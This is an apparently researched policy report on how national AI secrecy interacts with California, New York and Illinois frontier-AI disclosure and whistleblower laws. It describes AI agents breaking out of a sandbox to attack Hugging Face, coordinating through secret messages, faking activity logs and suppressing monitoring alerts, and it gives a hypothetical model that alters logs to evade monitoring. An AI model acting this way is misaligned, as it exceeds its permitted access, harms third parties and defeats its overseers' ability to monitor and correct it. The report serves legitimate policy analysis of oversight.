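# National AI Secrecy and Domestic Transparency Law: Whether Disclosure Duties and Whistleblower Protections Can Survive

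## Which secrets and which disclosures come into conflict

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, are subject to U.S. state and federal laws that can conflict. Several states have enacted disclosure duties, which require developers to publish information about a model's risks or report it to an authority. California also protects some employees who warn of danger. Federal law, however, lets the government keep information secret for national security reasons, and a government that believes its country leads the world in AI may want to hide the size of that lead.

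Suppose a company in California has trained a model far ahead of anything it sells. Its engineers use the model every day to write code and help design the next one, and nobody outside the company has access to it. Federal officials learn what the model can do and want to keep that from a rival country. But California's frontier AI law, SB 53 (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025), requires a large developer to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it makes of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. An employee whose job is to assess such risks, and who has good reason to think the model endangers the public, may also go to the state attorney general. The officials would prefer the company to send nothing and the employee to keep quiet. Whether they can insist on this depends largely on what kind of secret it is, and so far the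 secret belongs to the company, not the government.

AI companies already keep some models to themselves. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* describes how these systems do more and more of the research behind their own successors, while their dangers stay invisible to the public, policymakers and outside auditors. The essay calls for both more oversight of these systems and better protection of them against competitors, hackers and foreign adversaries. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) said that many earlier governance proposals had overlooked companies' internal use of models, and noted that an unreleased model had played a part in that summer's hacks by OpenAI's agents.

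A government might hide a lead in AI to prevent theft, since a rival that knows where the best model is knows what to steal. It might also want to prevent sabotage. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Barnett and Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extinction risk from AI, describe a possible world in which countries hold back one another's AI projects by threatening to interfere with them. The threat works only while each country can see roughly how far the others have got, so a country that hides its progress is harder to sabotage. Barnett and Scher also point out that such a standoff is stable only if visibility is high, so secrecy may protect a project while making the wider situation more dangerous.

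### Three kinds of disclosure

The simplest kind of disclosure is to the public. A developer posts a document on its website, where anyone can read it, including foreign intelligence services. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and a report with each new model they release. The law requires no release report for an unreleased model, so the public learns little about such models from these disclosures.

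Confidential disclosure to an authority has a much smaller audience. It includes the internal-use summary and incident reports, which are notices that an AI system has caused serious harm or come close to it, as the law defines these things. California exempts both from its public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services must restrict the internal-use summaries to staff who need to see them. To obtain these documents, a rival state would have to break into the office, recruit someone in it or wait for a leak. Their security depends on how well a state emergency agency can guard a document that a foreign intelligence service badly wants, a problem such agencies don't usually face.

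Disclosure by an employee differs from both because the company does not control it. Such a disclosure is protected, meaning the law forbids the employer to punish the employee for it, only if it concerns a listed subject and goes to a listed recipient. In California the recipients include the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people within the company, but not journalists.

These channels provide different information. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), the expert study that preceded SB 53, recommended whistleblower protections, outside evaluation and public information sharing as parts of an approach it called "trust but verify". It found that the industry had not settled on its own transparency norms. A published framework contains a company's promises, and a confidential summary gives an official the company's conclusions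 about its own risks. If either is false or omits the most damaging facts, an employee is the person most likely to know. An employee's warning is therefore hard to replace with more paperwork. It is also the disclosure that a secretive government has most reason to fear, because neither the company nor the government chooses its timing or contents.

### Three kinds of secrecy

Frontier developers protect most of what they hide as trade secrets, which are valuable information that a company keeps confidential for its own benefit, backed by civil and criminal law. Training methods and unpublished test results are typical examples. The company decides what to protect and can change its mind. The government does not own these secrets, but it has a stake in them. *Testimony Before the U.S. House Committee on the Judiciary*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology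 (CSET), treats both protecting the trade secrets of leading American AI companies and understanding what those companies are building as national security interests, and says the two "do not need to be in tension with each other". That seems right when a company discloses information to the federal government, but less obviously right when it discloses information to a state agency.

Governments also keep things confidential without classifying them. Officials can decline to publish a document, or they can handle it as controlled unclassified information, a label for unclassified material that law or policy still requires agencies to protect. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) at the National Archives treats this material as separate from classified information in its 2026 guidance on the use of AI tools. As an example of declining to publish, in August 2026 the White House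 had a framework for assessing powerful models before their release. It had discussed the framework with OpenAI and Anthropic, Semafor reported, but did not plan to make the details public. Such a refusal keeps the government's own papers confidential but does not by itself forbid a company to talk about its own model.

The US government classifies information by formally marking it secret because its release could damage national security, and unauthorized disclosure can be a crime. A company can give up a trade secret, and an official can decide to release an unpublished memo, but someone who merely holds classified information may not release it on their own judgment.

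Some of these secrets conflict with disclosure duties much more than others. Trade secrets conflict little with publication duties, because California lets developers redact them from what they publish. An official's private request for silence does not cancel a state duty, so a developer that honors the request and skips its report breaks state law, unless a federal contract or federal law backs the request. Classification creates a harder conflict, because state officials without a security clearance may not see the material, and a state law that protects employees from their employer is no defense against federal prosecution. How serious the conflict is therefore depends largely on whether the government can classify what a private company knows about its own model.

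### How information becomes classified

For the most part it cannot, at least under the ordinary rules. Those rules come from a presidential order, which President Barack Obama signed on December 29, 2009. ISOO's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets four conditions, and information must meet all of them:

1. An official with written authority to classify makes the decision. The President, the Vice President and agency heads have this authority, along with officials to whom they have given it.
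2. The government owns the information, produced it, had someone produce it on the government's behalf, or has it under its control.
3. The information fits one of eight categories. The list includes scientific, technological or economic matters relating to national security, and the capabilities or vulnerabilities of systems and infrastructure.
4. The official judges that a leak could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and can identify or describe the damage.

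Information is classified Confidential if a leak could cause damage, Secret if the damage could be serious, and Top Secret if it could be exceptionally grave. The official must also set a date or event that ends the secrecy. The default is ten years and the usual maximum is twenty-five.

A powerful AI model would easily meet most of these conditions. Its abilities are a technological matter, and if it can break into computer networks, an official can readily describe the damage. The obstacle is the condition about ownership and control. When a company trains a model with its own money on its own computers and measures what the model can do, the government does not own the results, did not produce them and did not order them. The order's definition of "information" has the same limit, covering only what the government owns, produces, commissions or controls. A private laboratory's own results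 are therefore not classified by default, however much they matter to national security.

Zhang and Henderson explain in *AI "Born Secret"?* that information normally starts out public and becomes secret only if the government deliberately makes it so. Mark and Scher (2025) reviewed proposals to classify AI research in *Governing AI R&D* and concluded that no agency has standing authority to do it, so Congress would have to grant that authority.

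Parts of the company's work can still fall within the government's power to classify. If the Department of Defense pays the developer to test its model against military networks, the developer is producing the results for the government. If government evaluators test the model themselves, their report belongs to the government. A contractor or licensee that originates information it believes needs classifying must protect it and send it to the responsible agency, which then has 30 days to decide. The same fact about the same model could easily appear in both a classified federal report and an unclassified company file. The word "control" is also open to argument. Handing over a model for a voluntary government test probably does not give the government control of everything else the developer knows about that model.

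Congress has made two exceptions that reach private work directly. Under the Atomic Energy Act, data on the design of nuclear weapons is "born secret", meaning it is classified from the moment anyone thinks of it. In 1979 the government used the act to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb that its writer had pieced together from interviews and public sources, though it dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material. Zhang and Henderson note that an AI model that reconstructs a bomb design from public sources could fall under the same rule. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government put a secrecy order on a patent application and forbid the inventor to reveal the invention. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) counted 5,680 such orders in effect at the end of fiscal year 2016, most of them on inventions with some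 government involvement. Neither act covers the general finding that a company's model is very capable, and a developer can avoid a secrecy order under the 1951 act by not applying for a patent.

Even where officials may classify information, the order forbids them to do so to conceal violations of law, inefficiency or administrative error, to prevent embarrassment to a person, organization or agency, or to restrain competition. An agency could not lawfully classify an AI incident to hide that a developer had broken its safety commitments or that the agency's own testers had missed something.

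Enforcing the ban is harder, because the people best placed to spot an abuse are those who already have access to the records. They can challenge a classification inside the agency and appeal to an interagency panel. Members of the public can also request a review, but without having seen the records. In ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026), the office's director, Michael Thomas, put the panel's backlog at more than 1,200 appeals, over half of them there because an agency had missed its deadline to respond. A developer can release several generations of models in the time an appeal may take.

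In the same notice, from August 2026, Thomas wrote that Executive Order 13526 defines the rules, and mentioned no amendment since 2009. This is good evidence that the order is still in force, but weaker evidence that every clause is unchanged, because the notice is about appeals, not the order's history.

### Preemption

Preemption is the rule that valid federal law displaces state law that conflicts with it or enters a field reserved to the federal government. The two conflict, for example, if a developer cannot obey a state reporting duty without breaking a federal secrecy law. As for reserved fields, Zhang and Henderson think the Atomic Energy Act may already keep states from regulating the risk that an AI model reveals nuclear secrets, because the Act has no clause that preserves state law.

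### Events from June 2024 to December 2026

- June 2024: Current and former employees of leading AI companies publish an open letter asking for a right to warn about the risks of the technology.
- September 2024: Governor Gavin Newsom vetoes SB 1047, an earlier California bill on frontier models, and asks for an expert report.
- June 2025: Bommasani and colleagues publish that report.
- September 2025: Newsom signs SB 53.
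- December 2025: New York's governor signs the RAISE Act, which also puts disclosure duties on large developers.
- January 2026: SB 53 takes effect.
- June 2026: President Donald Trump signs Executive Order 14409, which asks developers for a month of access to advanced models before release, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).
- July 2026: Illinois enacts a frontier AI law of its own.
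- August 2026: The White House finishes its review framework on time and keeps the contents to itself, as Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported.
- September 2026: Federal agencies face a lawsuit over the undisclosed framework, reported by Hale (2026), in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*.
- October 2026: The framework is still not public, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, writes.
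- December 2026: SB 53 is in force, and the New York and Illinois laws are weeks away from taking effect.

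## What developers must disclose by law, and what the laws let them withhold

California's SB 53 is the only one of the three state laws in force in December 2026, and New York rewrote its own law to resemble it, so the California text matters most. It places duties on two groups of companies. A frontier developer is one that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is one that also had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties and all of the fines fall on large developers.

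Many of the duties depend on the term "catastrophic risk", which the California Legislature defined narrowly. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight, doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

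### What California requires

A large developer must write a frontier AI framework, publish it on its website and follow it. The framework describes how the company decides that a model has become dangerous and how it responds. It also covers the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the risks of using models internally, including the risk that a model evades human oversight. The company must review the framework every year. It must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days of making it.

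SB 53 sets no minimum standard for how developers assess or manage catastrophic risks. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis written for legislators just before the final votes, called the bill "very light-touch" and noted that developers need only explain whether and how they assess and manage these risks. But a company breaks the law if it doesn't follow its own framework, so a specific promise carries more legal risk than a vague one.

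Outside groups have tried to hold OpenAI to SB 53. In February 2026, a watchdog claimed that the company had violated the law with a new model release, which OpenAI denied (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). In September, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, said that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for "loss of control", and had not done so (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). The group could make the September complaint only because it could compare OpenAI's public promise with what the company then published.

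The second public document is the transparency report, which a developer must publish by the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Smaller frontier developers must give only their website, a way to contact them, and the model's release date, supported languages, types of output, intended uses and any restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, how far outside evaluators took part, and what else they did to follow their framework. They can put all this in the "system card" that many already publish with a model.

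The disclosure duty begins when a developer "deploys" a model, which means letting a third party use it. Sharing a model with a third party mainly for development or evaluation doesn't count, so a company can give an unreleased model to a government laboratory for testing without having to publish anything about it.

For models that stay inside the company, the main duty is the internal-use summary. A large developer must send it to the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company chooses and gives the office in writing. The Cal OES unit that handles these filings reproduces the duty word for word on its web page, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, and has built a secure portal for them. Jonathan Snow, who runs the unit, told legislators in August 2026 that the summaries would help his staff spot patterns of risk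 that attackers might exploit, according to CalMatters' transcript of the hearing, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026).

Incident reports have a shorter deadline. Any frontier developer, large or not, must notify the same office within 15 days of discovering a "critical safety incident". The law recognizes four kinds:

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
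- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a frontier model, and death or bodily injury results.
- A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behavior, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The state's reporting form covers only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use.

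Only the deception category can apply before anyone has suffered harm. According to the committee's analysis, late amendments limited some of the other categories to events that result in harm. San Francisco Public Press' *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* covered this change under the heading "no harm, no need to report". If a foreign intelligence service stole the weights of the best American model and nobody was hurt, SB 53 would not require the developer to report it, so a government could keep the theft secret without conflicting with California's incident rule.

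SB 53 also forbids frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their framework. If federal officials asked a company to play down a dangerous model, the company could often stay silent, but it could not publish false reassurances about the model's catastrophic risks.

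A large developer that breaks these rules faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the attorney general can sue for it. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million. For a company that just meets the revenue threshold for a large developer, $1 million is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue, and for the leading developers the share is far smaller. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the penalty clause doesn't cover them.

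### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it, and she signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that her opening proposal was nearly identical to SB 53 and that legislators then negotiated a few stricter terms.

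The deadline for incident reports is one of the main differences between the laws. *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (Axios, 2025) reported that New York gives a company 72 hours from the time it determines that an incident has occurred, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Because the 72 hours start only when the company makes that determination, one that investigates for two weeks before reaching a conclusion might still meet the deadline.

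New York also gives a regulator more power than California does. The act creates an office inside the Department of Financial Services, which regulates the state's banks and insurers. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, notes that this office can make rules. California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the definitions of who is covered, and only the legislature can enact them. New York may therefore be able to ask for more detail without a new law, which makes it harder for a federal official to predict what the state will learn.

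Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026, effective at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). California's legislators considered requiring audits from 2030 but dropped the idea. Unlike paperwork, an audit requires a company to show an outsider some of the evidence behind its claims, so more people outside the company will know how its models behave.

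### Where SB 53 already makes room for secrecy

The California legislature expected some of this information to be sensitive. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a full copy of the act in a database of AI laws, contains the following provisions:

1. A developer may redact more than trade secrets from the documents it has to publish. It may also take out whatever it must to protect national security, public safety or its own cybersecurity, or to obey another law. It must describe what sort of material it removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy permits, and keep the full text for five years.
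2. The exemption from the state's public records law covers employees' reports to the state as well as incident reports and internal-use summaries. The legislature's stated reason is that releasing them could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident.
3. Within the Office of Emergency Services, only staff who need the internal-use summaries may see them.
4. The office and the attorney general may pass incident reports and employees' reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. Before doing so they must "strongly consider" any risk to national security, trade secrets, public safety or the developer's cybersecurity.
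5. From January 1, 2027, the office must report on critical safety incidents every year, but only in anonymized and aggregated form. It must leave out anything that would compromise national security, public safety, or a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, or that another law prohibits it from releasing. The attorney general's yearly report on employees' warnings has similar limits.
6. The definition of "catastrophic risk" excludes risks from lawful activity of the federal government.

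The act also does not apply where it conflicts with federal contracts or is preempted by federal law, and it lets the state accept equivalent federal incident rules in place of its own.

Redaction gives companies the most freedom. A company decides for itself what national security requires it to redact, without approval from any state or federal official. It must explain its redactions, but the explanation may be vague if a fuller one would reveal the secret. The five-year rule provides some check, since the attorney general could later ask for the original and compare it with the published version. However, SB 53 lets companies redact only the documents they publish, not incident reports or internal-use summaries. California protects those by restricting who may read them, so the redaction clause does not help a company that thinks a fact is too dangerous for the state itself to hold.

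The instruction to "strongly consider" national security requires officials to think about the danger but doesn't forbid them to share a report. The act expressly allows officials to pass on certain documents, but internal-use summaries aren't on the list. Officials are therefore probably less likely to share those summaries than incident reports, though the act doesn't ban sharing them outright. Snow told the August hearing that his center worked directly with the FBI, the Department of Homeland Security and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, so an incident report could well reach federal officials through the state.

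The exclusion for federal activity has limits too. If the military used a frontier model in a lawful cyber operation that caused $2 billion in damage, the developer wouldn't have to treat that as a catastrophic risk in its framework or reports. But if the developer lost control of the model and someone died, it would still have to report the incident, because the rule on loss of control doesn't depend on the definition of catastrophic risk. The exclusion also covers only what the government does, so it doesn't apply to a company that trains and uses a model for its own purposes, even if the government has a strong interest in the result.

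New York very likely shares most of these provisions, because its amended law started from California's wording and the reported changes made it stricter mainly in deadlines and enforcement. Law firms' summaries describe the two states' key definitions as aligned, which suggests that the exclusion for federal activity carried over. According to IRMI, a publisher on risk and insurance, New York's incident form requires the same four pieces of information as California's, including whether the incident involved internal use. The redaction and confidentiality rules probably match too, but New York's Department of Financial Services can make its own rules, so the two states may handle sensitive reports differently in practice.

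### An example: a model that deceives its monitors

Suppose a large developer in California has a frontier model that it uses only for its own programming. On March 1, 2027, an engineer discovers that the model has been altering its activity logs so that the monitoring system won't detect it collecting passwords. Nobody had set up a test to provoke this. The company concludes the same day that the behavior demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk, which makes it a critical safety incident. If the company is also subject to New York's law, the dates are as follows.

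| Date | What the company or the state must do | Who learns of it |
|---|---|---|
| March 2, 2027 | Give 24-hour notice, but only if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Police or another suitable authority |
| March 4, 2027 | File New York's report, 72 hours after the company's decision | New York's new AI office |
| March 16, 2027 | File California's report, 15 days after discovery | Office of Emergency Services |
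| March 31, 2027 | Send the next internal-use summary, if the company uses calendar quarters | Emergency services staff with a need to know |
| May 1, 2027 | Publish a revised framework and a justification, if the company made a material change on April 1 | The public |
| January 1, 2028 | Produce California's yearly report on incidents | The legislature and the governor |

The public gets no notice of the incident. A change to the framework might hint at it, for example if the company explains that it has tightened its monitoring of internal models. Ten months after the discovery, the yearly report may count the incident without naming the company. Only a handful of companies train such models, so the office may have to be vague to keep the report anonymous. LAist also pointed out that the material reaching legislators and the governor may omit whatever the companies call trade secrets.

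If the company started selling the model in September 2027, it would have to publish a transparency report summarizing its catastrophic risk assessments and their results. A candid company would probably mention the altered logs, but the report has no required entry for past incidents. If the company never released the model, it would not have to publish a transparency report.

The example assumes the company decided that the altered logs "materially" increased the risk of a catastrophe. If it found them worrying but decided they didn't meet that standard, it would file no incident report in either state. California might still learn something from the March 31 summary, if the company had assessed the episode and included it. A member of the public can report an incident through the state's portal, though few outsiders would know of one. Otherwise the state would depend on an employee coming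 forward.

OpenAI similarly reported in early October 2026 that agents it had deployed internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, and California's attorney general later cited this disclosure in court (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). If OpenAI also filed a report under SB 53, that report is confidential.

### The Hugging Face break-in

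The first serious test of SB 53 came in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explained that OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack and had switched off the filters that normally stop them. The models found an unknown flaw in the one service that connected their isolated test environment to outside software libraries. They moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access, then broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to their test.

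The San Francisco news outlet Mission Local, citing the research nonprofit METR, reported that about 1,200 agents found a shared message board and 700 of them joined the attack. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the attack lasted about two and a half days and that Hugging Face said the intruders had accessed five customer datasets.

Snow told legislators that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. That is plainly correct for most of the law's categories. Nobody died or suffered bodily injury, so the rules on stolen weights and loss of control did not apply. The definition of catastrophic risk covers autonomous cyberattacks and escapes from a developer's control, and the agents did both, but the known damage was far below $1 billion.

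The deception category is harder to dismiss. The statute excludes only evaluations designed to elicit deception aimed at the developer's own controls or monitoring, which is narrower than KQED's statement that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. OpenAI had designed its evaluation to measure hacking, yet some of the agents left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, which looks much like deceiving the developer. The remaining question is whether this demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk". One could argue that it did, because hundreds of agents coordinated an attack on a real company, or that it didn't, because a break-in with limited damage is weak evidence about the chance of a disaster costing $1 billion. Snow didn't tell the hearing which part of the definition the incident had failed to meet. A spokesperson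 for his office told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

SB 53 also doesn't require developers to report incidents involving models outside its definition of a frontier model, though it encourages them to. Anthropic reviewed about 141,000 of its own test logs after the OpenAI news and found three cases in which its models gained access to real organizations' systems. Kyla Guru, who manages the company's cyber threats policy, told the August hearing that one of the models involved was not a frontier model and suggested the law's threshold might need to be lowered. The Department of Technology must give the legislature its first recommendations on the definition by January 1, 2027.

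No report under SB 53 is publicly known, about this incident or any other. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan asked Snow whether the portal had received any. He replied that his office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the OpenAI incident fell below the threshold, but he did not say whether any reports had been received. Because the filings are confidential, there may be reports that the public doesn't know about. Bauer-Kahan said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". The first yearly report could at least show whether the state has reviewed any incidents.

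Most of what the public knows about the break-in comes from disclosures the law didn't require. Hugging Face announced on July 16 that an intruder had breached its systems, and OpenAI publicly connected the attack to its own models on July 21. If SB 53 had applied, OpenAI would have had to send the state a confidential report by about August 5. Bauer-Kahan thought the voluntary accounts were probably more useful to the state than anything SB 53 would have produced. She seems to be right for this incident, since the public would have learned nothing from a brief statement to one office.

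But OpenAI controlled how much those accounts covered. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, examined 18 days of activity, from June 26 to July 13, although OpenAI had noticed irregular behavior in May. They also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had responded. Reuters later tied OpenAI to a separate incident in May that the company had not disclosed, in which agents hijacked a German website. To hide such events, a government would only have to persuade the company to stop disclosing them voluntarily.

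In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, believes SB 1047 would have covered the break-in. Governor Newsom's office replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs".

California eventually turned to other laws. On November 16, 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI, and the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and a public nuisance statute on its first page. The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, so a breach of another statute, including SB 53, could in principle support a claim. Bonta alleges that OpenAI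 tested models it knew to be dangerous without adequate monitoring, broke its own internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards. He wants a court to order changes, impose penalties of $2,500 per violation for each defendant, and make the company give up any profits from the alleged violations.

In the allegation that matters most for disclosure law, Bonta says that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Xinhua's account of the complaint, the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. The rest may have been minor, and the company and the state may count incidents differently. But if the figures are right, the public had heard of about a third of the cases, and the state learned the total through an investigation rather than routine reporting.

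Bonta alleges that OpenAI gave limited responses even to subpoenas, providing public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI told the Associated Press that it had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to address the problem since July, that it would keep working with Bonta's office and that the suit singled it out for a challenge every major laboratory faces. No court has ruled on the allegations.

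### The European duty

The same companies must also report incidents in Europe, and the United States cannot cancel that duty. Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. The duty has applied since August 2, 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it with fines since August 2, 2026. The delays the Commission proposed in November 2025 mainly concerned the act's rules for high-risk systems, not this duty. Europe's definition of a serious incident includes serious harm to property or the environment, with no $1 billion minimum. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, sets deadlines of two to fifteen days, with five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights.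 European officials must keep the reports confidential, but an American agency might object more strongly to disclosure to foreign officials than to an office in Sacramento. The duty applies to models placed on the European market, so it is less certain whether it covers a model that never leaves the company. If the United States made it a crime to report an incident involving a model sold in Europe, the developer would have to break one of the two laws or withdraw the model from Europe, and withdrawing it would not excuse a report already due.

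## Three views on whether secrecy or disclosure should give way

The best-known arguments about secret AI development are older than California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025. In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner argued for locking down the laboratories. In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo argued against developing AI in secret. Both men had worked at OpenAI, and both thought AI might match people at nearly all intellectual work before 2030. They disagree about who should know when that happens. Other writers would tell the public about the dangers and let only officials and vetted inspectors see the rest. Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo weren't writing about state disclosure laws, so applying their arguments to such laws takes some inference.

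### The case for secrecy

Aschenbrenner sets out the argument in Situational Awareness' *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of the long essay series he published after leaving OpenAI. It has four main premises:

1. The first country to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, will gain a decisive military advantage.
2. A rival can copy the work cheaply, because a finished model is only a large file and the key ideas behind it fit into a short conversation.
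3. Private companies can't keep out a determined intelligence service, and competition discourages them from trying.
4. A country with a long lead has time to make its AI safe, and a country with a short lead doesn't.

He concludes that the United States should guard frontier AI as closely as it guards the blueprints of its bombers and submarines.

Aschenbrenner wants to protect both a model's weights and the technical breakthroughs that make the model possible, which he calls algorithmic secrets. He thought these secrets could be worth as much as a 10-fold to 100-fold increase in computing power. He also thought protecting them was more urgent than protecting the weights, because companies were already making the breakthroughs and thousands of people had access to them. He predicted that American companies would leak the most important ones to China within 12 to 24 months, a period that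 ended in June 2026.

He uses the premise about time to answer people who fear AI itself more than they fear China. He argues that a country with a lead of one or two years could spend an extra six months on safety research at the critical moment, while a country with a lead of one or two months would have to race. He accepts that tight security slows research, and that a company losing 10 percent of its speed may fall behind its American competitors. But he thinks the country does better with protected research at 90 percent speed than with faster research that China steals immediately.

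Aschenbrenner expects that such security would require researchers to work in sealed, government-approved rooms under constant monitoring, with less freedom to leave and the threat of prison for leaking. Those conditions would make it hard for employees to give the warnings that SB 53 protects.

Aschenbrenner takes his main historical example from Richard Rhodes's history of the atomic bomb. In the fall of 1940, the physicist Enrico Fermi found that graphite absorbed few enough neutrons to be useful for a chain reaction. Another physicist, Leo Szilard, persuaded him not to publish. A few months later in Germany, Walther Bothe measured graphite's neutron absorption incorrectly and decided that graphite wouldn't work. He had no published figure to check his result against, and the German project chose heavy water. Aschenbrenner thinks that choice doomed the project.

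Fermi's figure was a technical measurement that German scientists could have used immediately. The state laws don't require developers to publish anything like it. The graphite story is therefore a much better argument for secrecy about methods than for secrecy about risks.

Jeremie and Edouard Harris, of the firm Gladstone AI, took the argument further in *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025). After a year of research and more than 100 interviews, they concluded that Chinese intelligence had almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI company. Until the companies are secure, they wrote, "there is no lead for us to lose." The claim rests heavily on interviews with unnamed insiders, and whole passages of the public report are blacked out, so outsiders can't easily check it.

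If they are right, the implications for disclosure law are unclear. Harris and Harris see a reason to build secure facilities quickly. But if Chinese spies are already reading the companies' files, a risk summary sent to a California office gives away very little, and disclosure would start to do harm only after security had improved.

They also don't want the companies to keep secrets from the U.S. government. A former researcher told them that companies were cracking down on technical staff they suspected of talking to it. They argue that, as a result, China may at times know more about OpenAI's latest advances than the U.S. government does. If there is a national project, they want it to have strong oversight modeled on the nuclear chain of command, so that no one person or group can use the technology unchecked.

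The most specific proposal for classifying AI comes from a critic of government secrecy. Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist who has written books on secrecy and leaks, was responding to a call by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for mandatory transparency. Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, agreed that disclosure was worthwhile but argued that it could not stop espionage or sabotage. He proposed three levels of regulation:

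- Low-risk models would stay unregulated, with perhaps enough public disclosure for outside groups to monitor them.
- Developers of intermediate-risk models would have to publish information and carry out safety evaluations, while the state enforced secrecy for weights and new algorithms.
- High-risk models would come under a new classification system that treats both the models and the methods of building them as state secrets. Staff would need federal clearances.

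Under Arnold's plan, a model would move up a level if it could make decisions autonomously, plan strategically, keep pursuing its goals when people tried to stop it, or serve military as well as civilian purposes. Several of these abilities also make a model dangerous to the public. California increases a developer's disclosure duties as its models and revenue grow, but Arnold's plan would increase public disclosure only up to the middle level and then probably reduce it, leaving the public with the least information about the most dangerous models.

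Senior officials have since adopted some of this language. On June 30, 2026, CIA Director John Ratcliffe said it would not be "misplaced" to call the abilities of frontier models "akin to digital nuclear weapons", according to The Record's *CIA chief highlights major shifts in agency’s tech approach*. He also warned of adversaries trying to "steal and manipulate America's lead", as quoted in Bursa's *Digital nuclear weapons*. These remarks show how seriously the CIA takes AI, but they didn't include a request to change disclosure law.

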